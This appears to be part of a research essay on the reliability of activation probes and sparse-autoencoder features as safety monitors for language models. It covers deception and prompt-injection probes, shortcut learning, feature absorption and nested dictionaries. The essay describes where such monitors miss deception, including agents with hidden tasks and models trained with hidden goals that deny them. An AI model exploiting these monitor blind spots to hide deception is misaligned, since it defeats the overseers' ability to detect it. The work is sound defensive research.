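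Deception probes have a similar weakness. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the test text was false or about lying but wasn't meant to mislead anyone, such as sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" and an actor reciting a character's excuse. The probes flagged 87 to 100 per cent of these texts as deceptive. They did better on translations and paraphrases of a lie, wrongly flagging fewer than 36 per cent. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, one probe flagged 96 per cent of the answers and the other 4 per cent, although both were supposed to detect deception.

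Some harm probes seem to depend on only a few striking words, not even on the topic. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that, for this reason, misclassify talk of strategy in a game as harmful intent.

### One shortcut at a time

Each new kind of negative example removes only the shortcut it exposes. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied attacks in which somebody hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent will read. The usual negatives are other moments in the same attacked conversations. These moments differ from the attack in their position and in how much the agent has just read. A classifier that used only this information, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test.

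Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of negatives. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the attack. A look-alike puts a harmless notice inside the attack's formatting. These are the median false-alarm rates for six models:

| Negatives | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| usual | 57% | 96% |
| usual and clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| usual and look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
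| all three | 16% | 9% |

Clean twins mostly correct the probe's reliance on position, and look-alikes mostly correct its reliance on formatting, much as "cold" and "loud" each rule out a different mistake about "hot". In applications that were new to the probe, the final version detected only 58 per cent of attacks without special formatting at the default threshold, compared with 95 per cent for a standard probe. Part of this gap comes from the threshold, because the final version was better than the standard probe at ranking these attacks above their clean twins.

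A probe meant to detect lies can instead detect whether an answer follows instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. In Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes they tested scored below 0.4 on such examples, which is worse than guessing. The exception gave reversed results on several other tests.

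A new probe, trained on true and false statements plus questions on which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, scored 1.0 on the brackets test. That is unsurprising, because its training data contained the same conflict between truth and obedience. A better test used true and false answers given under personas, such as a flat-earther. The new probe scored 0.976 on this test, compared with 0.885 for a similar probe trained without the extra questions. In Gemma 4, one earlier probe passed every test for known confusions but scored only 0.171 on the personas, so there must be at least one more shortcut that nobody has identified.

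Good negatives also require more work. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that in many public safety datasets the label can be predicted from the words alone. They wrote pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a question about printing passable "twenty pound notes" and the same question about "stage money". They also tracked words that appeared too often under one label and used them under the other in later pairs.

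A probe trained on a million labelled true and false statements had an error (1 minus the AUROC) of 0.18 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.056 in one with 72 billion. Closing half the gap between guessing and the best achievable error took about 8,200 labels in the small model but only 240 in the large one. A few hundred carefully chosen pairs may therefore be enough for a large model but nearly useless for a small one.

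### What control tasks and causal checks rule out

According to *DANGERLENS* (2026), control and intervention studies examine how the information a probe recovers relates to the model's computation, and how much the probe contributes to the result. Control tasks measure the probe's contribution. In the version John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Suppose a probe labels birds with 95 per cent accuracy. If it also learns the random labels with 90 per cent accuracy, it can memorise individual words, so its accuracy on birds is weak evidence of how the model represents them. If it reaches only 55 per cent on the random labels, memorisation is a poor explanation for its accuracy on birds. The probe might still be detecting animals in general if the non-bird examples included no other animals, and a control task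 doesn't correct for that.

Another control is to shuffle the correct answers, as Sakata and colleagues did with the parents in their hierarchies. They swapped parents only within the same domain and level, so a method that recognised only that Tokyo is a place, or that its parent must be a country, would have done equally badly on the real and shuffled pairs. Accuracy dropped sharply on the shuffled pairs, which rules out a method that detects only domains and levels, whereas a control with random labels can't rule this out.

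We can also test a probe by holding its supposed target constant. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applied probes to responses that made no claim, so none could be a lie. The probes still distinguished responses from a model instructed to be honest from those of a model instructed to be deceptive. Many deception probes are trained using such instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), for example, lists pairs such as "You are a helpful and forthright AI" and "You are a helpful and misleading AI". A probe that separates the pair may have learned to recognise the instruction without learning anything about lies.

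None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information. In Qwen3 14B, Sakata and colleagues' directions identified the right parent for 80 per cent of organisms, but steering with them succeeded in only 12 per cent of cases. The model may still use the hierarchy, though. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for changing it, so a direction that fails at steering may still be good for detection.

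A successful intervention must also be specific, because steering one concept also affects related ones. Gupta and colleagues cite a refusal direction that researchers found in several models in 2024. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests but hardly changed their scores on general benchmarks. Similarly, removing a bird direction should change what the model writes about owls but not what it writes about trout.

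| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| random label for each word | the probe memorises words | it detects a related property |
| answers shuffled within a domain | it detects only domain and level | the model doesn't use the information |
| words or text lengths alone | if they do badly, a shortcut of that type | other shortcuts |
| removing or adding the direction | the direction has no effect | the effect comes through a related concept |

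### When a general feature falls silent

A sparse autoencoder is trained without chosen negative examples, but its training introduces another bias by rewarding the use of as few features as possible. This can stop a general feature from firing on some of the cases it should cover. Let b and o be directions for "bird" and "owl", both of length 1 and at right angles, and let the activation for an owl be b + o. A dictionary with a feature for each direction represents the owl with two active features, whose strengths add up to 2. A dictionary with a single feature along b + o uses one, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reproduce the activation exactly, but the single feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The dictionary therefore tends to learn an owl feature that includes the bird direction, and a "bird" feature that fires on robins and sparrows but not on owls.

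Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this **feature absorption**. They showed in a small simulation that it depends on hierarchy. The autoencoder recovered all four artificial features when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the more general feature stopped firing whenever both were present. Hyponymy, which Lyons used to give a vocabulary its hierarchy, has this structure, since every owl is a bird. A standard sparse autoencoder is therefore likely to distort it.

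First letters can be used to test for absorption in a real model because the right answers are known. One dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has a feature that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature fires on "short" instead. It points only slightly in the direction for S, with a cosine of 0.12, but it fires about five times as strongly as the general feature normally does, which makes up for the difference. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on whether Gemma gave the right first letter, and removing the feature's S component beforehand eliminated that effect. Gemma therefore had the information that "short" begins with S, even though the general feature didn't fire.

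Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. They distinguish it from **feature splitting**, in which more specific features replace a general one, such as one for words with a capital L and another for words with a lowercase l. Splitting is easier to notice and often harmless. Absorption is more dangerous for monitoring because a feature that looks reliable on most examples can still miss a common case. For example, a "deception" feature might not activate on one frequent kind of deception because that kind has its own feature.

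Absorption can also make a dictionary look like one of Trier's fields. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of different sizes on a small model of children's stories. With 300 features, one fired on female words in general, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the general one no longer fired on that name. The new feature had taken over part of the general one's range, as a new grade takes over part of its neighbour's range in Trier's school scales. But the language model was the same, so the change came entirely from the dictionary. The regions that Li and colleagues found among dictionary features could also reflect the dictionary rather than the model.

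### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is a nested design named after Russian dolls. Their Matryoshka autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 features, and the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 must also work as dictionaries on their own. Apart from a small additional term, the training minimises

L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the activation rebuilt from only the first m features, and the sum runs over the five sizes. If "bird" is among the first 2,048 features and "owl" is not, the smallest dictionary has to represent owls with the bird feature. If that feature stopped firing on owls, the smallest dictionary would do worse, however good the owl feature was.

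These are the results with an average of 40 active features per token, compared with a standard design:

| | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50 per cent longer, but the large reduction in absorption easily justifies that. The absorption test still concerns spelling, however, so it would be useful to know whether a "bird" feature in a nested dictionary also covers owls and penguins.

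The method's first features are those that contribute most to rebuilding the data, and these need not be the general terms in a hierarchy. *HiPACE* (2026) shows that the theoretical argument for the method needs a further assumption, for example about how the data are centred, to guarantee that they are. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial data in which another design recovered a hierarchy that the Matryoshka design recovered only partly. It also notes that earlier designs, including Matryoshka, learn features independently and can't show which are related. A nested dictionary may contain both "bird" and "owl" without recording that an owl is a kind of bird.

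### Does the label name a domain, a member or a relation?

Labelling a dictionary feature by the texts on which it fires most strongly is like judging a probe by its positive examples alone. If the top twenty texts for a feature are all about owls, "owls" is a natural label. But the feature could also respond a little less strongly to hawks, and in that case it would represent birds of prey. Labelling a feature should therefore include texts about its nearest neighbours:

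| Suggested label | Test text | Result that would change the label |
|---|---|---|
| owl | a hawk | if it fires, the feature covers a wider group |
| bird | a trout | if it fires, the feature may name the domain of animals |
| bird | an empty nest | if it fires, the feature may track a topic |
| bird | an owl, a penguin | if it is silent, other features may have absorbed these cases |

A probe trained mainly on outright falsehoods should be labelled "falsehood" rather than "deception", because deception also includes concealment, equivocation and more. In *AgentDecept*, the probe for falsification caught 56.8 per cent of its targets at the 2 per cent threshold. A combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation caught 35.9 per cent, even though falsification made up most of its examples.

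Labels that name a relation are harder to justify. A feature describes one activation, whereas a relation needs two words and often an order. Suppose an activation combines features for "owl", "bird" and "is a kind of":

f(owl) + f(bird) + f(kind of).

The sum is the same whatever the order of its terms, so it doesn't show whether owls are birds or birds are owls. Separate features for "owl as the specific term" and "bird as the general term" can solve this for a single pair. But if the activation also contains "trout as the specific term" and "fish as the general term", the sum doesn't show whether "owl" belongs with "bird" or with "fish".

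A separate feature for each pair would remove the ambiguity but isn't practical. The 11,735 nouns that Nava and Wyart took from WordNet form about 138 million ordered pairs, four times as many as the 34 million features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Maps and pair scores avoid this problem because they compare two vectors. Diera and Scherp's results also suggest that relations don't correspond to single features, since they used held-out data to choose the number of features per relation and settled on 256 in Llama. A feature labelled "hyponymy" would more plausibly detect definitions, or phrases such as "is a type of", than record which words stand in the relation.

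### Is it enough that a detector works?

An engineer could object that if a probe catches dangerous messages, it makes no practical difference whether it has found a field, a relation or something that no linguist has named. There is good evidence for this view. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that caught 93.1 per cent of the harmful passages in new transcripts of AI agents, at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless transcripts. The probe was still improving after a million labelled passages. Wu and Wei could usually predict the error of a probe on a larger model to within 0.02 from results on smaller models, without any account of how the models represent truth or harm.

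The best case for probes comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, labelled by whether the model says something it believes to be false. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads activations from many tokens and layers and assumes little about how concepts are represented. In a test of agents with hidden tasks, their strongest probes reached an AUROC of 98.7 per cent, against 97.7 per cent for the best monitor that read only the text of the agents' actions.

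They also trained two models to have different hidden goals, then had both deny having the first model's goal, so only the first model was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. Neither the topic nor the wording can explain this result. The two models had different training, so their activations may differ in other ways, but this is a much smaller worry than a probe that fires whenever somebody mentions lying.

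This success depended on carefully contrasting false denials with honest ones, their closest possible neighbours. Much of the training data also combines a true or false first answer with a true or false reply to "Did you answer accurately?", so that a lie earlier in the conversation doesn't give away the label. The engineer needs examples from the same lexical field, even without a theory of such fields.

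The view holds best where a probe is used as a first filter that takes little compute, followed by a more careful check. In the invented example, the broad probe flags 705 of the 10,000 messages, including 45 of the 50 deceptive ones. A slower system then has to read 93 per cent fewer messages, so a precision of 6 per cent may be acceptable. If the same probe blocked messages automatically, it would block 660 harmless ones.

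A probe's good performance is less convincing when conditions change, because the probe may rely on a shortcut that fails on new messages. Knowing what the probe responds to helps predict when it will fail. Gupta and colleagues accept that evidence about behaviour can be enough to begin monitoring, but ask for causal evidence when a safety argument has to hold under new conditions. A working detector also doesn't justify claims about the model itself, such as that it has a single concept of deception. Nor does an inactive feature show that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

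### Four checks

- **Negatives from the same field.** Train and test on these as well as on unrelated examples, and report the false alarms for each group separately, at a threshold chosen beforehand. For a dictionary feature, look for members of the category on which it is silent.
- **Results with and without the domain mean.** After this subtraction, the temperature detector (3, 1, −3) gives "hot" and "loud" the same score of 1, which reveals that it had been separating them by domain.
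- **Direction, for asymmetric relations.** Test "owl, bird" and "bird, owl", and add false pairs such as "owl, fish". Otherwise a probe for hyponymy could succeed just by recognising that "bird" and "fish" are general terms.
- **Context.** Test "crane" in sentences about marshes and building sites, and "red" and "white" in texts about wine and traffic lights. If the probe will monitor long conversations, test it on long conversations from the model that it will monitor.
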